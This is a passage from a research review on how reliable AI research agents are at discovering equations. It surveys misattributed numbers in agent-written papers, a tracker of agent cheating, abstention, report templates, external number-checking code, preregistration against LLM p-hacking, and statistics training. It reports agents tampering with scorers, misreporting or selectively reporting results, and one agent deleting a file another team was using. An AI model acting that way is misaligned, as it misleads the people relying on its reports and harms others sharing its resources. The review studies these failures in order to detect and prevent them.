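Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values in the wrong place. Because the sample over-represented some kinds of number, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate the share across all the papers at 81%. In one case, a running time of 1.57 seconds was reported as a multiplier for the cost of a quantum circuit. Elsewhere, a standard deviation was given as an average error, and the result of a single run as the average of three.

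Some of the six numbers without a source came from earlier papers, and the agent may have calculated others without saving them, so they are not necessarily fabricated. Most of the misattributed numbers look like honest errors, although the labels do not record whether the mistakes tended to favour the agent's claims. Tracing numbers also cannot rule out selective reporting, since a correctly sourced number may be the best of 50 runs.

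The judge's verdicts need caution too. On a sample of 30 papers, a second AI judge passed 12 and the original judge passed 6.

### What a cheating rate measures

Cheating rates measure a different kind of behaviour. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). For example, one agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using. The rates range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

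The cheating rates are relevant when an agent could alter the code that scores its equations or read the held-out data. They do not show how often it would report a false law, because an agent can misread a p-value without cheating in this sense, and one that cheats might admit it.

### Permission to stop

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that it may decline. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combined an explicit instruction to abstain with a gate that could block an answer, and tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. The models gave false answers to at most two of the 50 questions (4%), but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini declined 10% of the questions that had an answer.

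The paper also used 100 questions for which abstaining was always correct. A system that never answers would get full marks on those, so only the mixed set can show whether a system abstains when it should answer. Both sets are easier than model discovery in one respect. Missing information is often apparent from the question, but an agent has to search for equations and test them before it can conclude that a dataset supports none.

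*APOD* (Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from model discovery. APOD is an agent that looks for differential equations describing how a drug or a tumour behaves across a group of patients. After each fit, it considers the residuals, whether the data determine the constants, and whether the equations are biologically plausible. It may stop early if more searching seems unlikely to help. The paper compares APOD with a reduced version that used the same language model but had no instructions on reasoning or stopping, received only summary scores, and automatically kept the candidate with the lowest BIC, adjusted for sample size.

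| Result on 15 simulated datasets | Full version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the true structure | 96% of 150 | 88% of 75 |
| Typical number of models tested | 10 | 37 |
| Typical running time | 4 minutes | 11 minutes |

With the full instructions, 4% of runs ended in a wrong structure, compared with 12% without them. The size of the improvement is uncertain because all nine failures of the reduced version came from four datasets. On a fifth dataset, the reduced version did better, with no failures in five runs, while the full version had two in ten.

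Ferrara and colleagues made several changes at once, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of the stopping instructions. It also didn't test abstention. Every dataset had a true structure that the agent could have written down, so the agent could stop searching but had no reason to return nothing. Stopping early can itself cause a false claim. APOD's preferred model after the first round had the right structure in only 67% of runs, and later rounds corrected 44 of the 49 wrong ones. Builders should therefore let an agent report failure at any time but require certain checks before it reports success.

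### Fixed report formats

A fixed format can stop an agent from leaving out an inconvenient section. Meta's agent writes its formal reports through a program that produces a report only if every section is filled in and every table and figure comes from the analysis code. Daley and colleagues tested their three most common kinds of report and found that repeated requests produced more similar reports with this program than with free-form writing.

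However, similar reports can all be wrong, and the comparison did not measure false claims or missed findings. Weaker evidence comes from an internal question-and-answer forum, where the agent had no template to fill in and no results to cite. A language model judged its answers there correct less often, but the questions were also different. Daley and colleagues accept that the agent's main tools take fixed requests, which makes common analyses reliable but rules out some unusual ones.

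A template that requires an equation can also lead an agent to invent one if it hasn't found an acceptable one. The template should therefore accept "no model met the standard" as a complete entry.

### Checks by code outside the agent

Code that the agent cannot change can check a claim without relying on the agent's judgement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces the numbers in a paper to the agent's result files. Searching for the value alone is almost useless, because 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers appear somewhere in the files, so the program also compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. It then repeats the comparison with slightly altered values and certifies the number only if the paper's value matches better than every altered one.

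They compared the program with a language model that saw the same evidence as the human annotators.

| Outcome for the labelled results | Outside program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | 7 | 19 |
| Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | 78 | About 150 |

The program let through far fewer false numbers, but it failed to certify about half of the true ones. A person should check any number it does not certify, since most such numbers were supported. When the program and the language model both accepted a number, it was supported in 51 of 52 cases.

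Such a program can catch misattribution and fabrication, but it has to rerun the agent to detect selective reporting. Rewolinski and colleagues' two checks rerun the agent, and they would have warned a user against a positive conclusion on six of the 11 datasets. The study can't show how many true findings the checks would reject, because nobody knows the right answers for the real data. The checks also need many runs, although five to ten per condition were usually enough.

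Miao and colleagues propose a related measure, the m-value, which is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents try many analyses and record them all. For the human studies of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%, which suggests some selection. The measure depends on which analyses the agents classify as plausible, and an extreme result can still be correct.

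### Preregistration

An agent that must commit to its analysis before seeing the results has fewer chances to pick an analysis that gives a favourable result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested a strict version of this rule for research that uses a language model as a measuring instrument. In one of their tasks, a model reads two days of a person's food diary and judges which day had fewer calories. A researcher who wants a particular result could keep rewording the prompt until the model produces it. Under the proposed rule, the researcher publishes the prompt and the analysis plan, then runs them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so the researcher cannot have tuned the prompt to that model.

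Thomas and colleagues tried 11 prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks with no real effect. When a prompt or setting produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases in one task and 32 of 44 in the other, or about 73% overall. They also created real effects in the food-diary data. The next model detected these about as often as a repeat with the same model did, so checking results on the next model did not detectably increase missed findings. The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days.

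Much of the protection may come simply from testing again. In the food-diary task, an effect was false if the model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases when the true rate was about half. If the next model had answered at random, it would have had about a 69% chance of picking the second day fewer than 53 times, close to the 73% that Thomas and colleagues observed. A final test on newly collected data would probably protect an equation search in a similar way, without the wait for a new model.

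Preregistering only part of an analysis is less effective. Miao and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate, but the remaining choices, such as which controls to include, were enough for agents with opposite beliefs to report different results. A preregistration for model discovery should therefore cover the candidate library, the treatment of outliers, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing the winner. Meta now audits its agent's sessions for searches across measures or time periods and for data removed after the fact, but Daley and colleagues do not report how well the audits work.

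### Training for sound hypothesis testing

Developers can also reward a model for correct statistics instead of approval. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) created 8,642 simulated tasks with known answers, including some with no effect, and used them to train two small open models. Most of the reward depended on how close the model's p-value was to the correct one. The paper evaluated the models on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. Each task requires the agent to choose a statistical test, run it and decide whether the data show an effect.

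| Right conclusions on P-Bench | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model before training | 61.4% | 37.5% |
| Smaller model after training | 87.0% | 63.4% |
| Larger model after training | 87.4% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 58.3% |

One task shows the kind of mistake the training can prevent. The question was whether a tumour's mutation count is related to its purity, and a few extreme points in the data created an apparent link. GPT-5.4 identified the extreme points but still used ordinary linear regression and reported a significant relationship. The trained model used a rank-based test, which extreme values affect much less, and correctly reported no significant relationship.

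Better statistical judgement accounts for only part of the improvement. In one run of the smaller model on all 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 185 to 36 after training, while wrong choices of method fell from 50 to 29. The published results do not separate false findings from missed ones, so they show that the trained model is right more often, but not whether it is better at reporting that it found nothing.

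P-Bench covers one hypothesis at a time, at a fixed significance level of 5%, and does not test whether an agent corrects for multiple comparisons. An agent that searches for an equation may compare thousands of formulas, so it could do well on P-Bench and still mistake a formula that fits by chance for a law.
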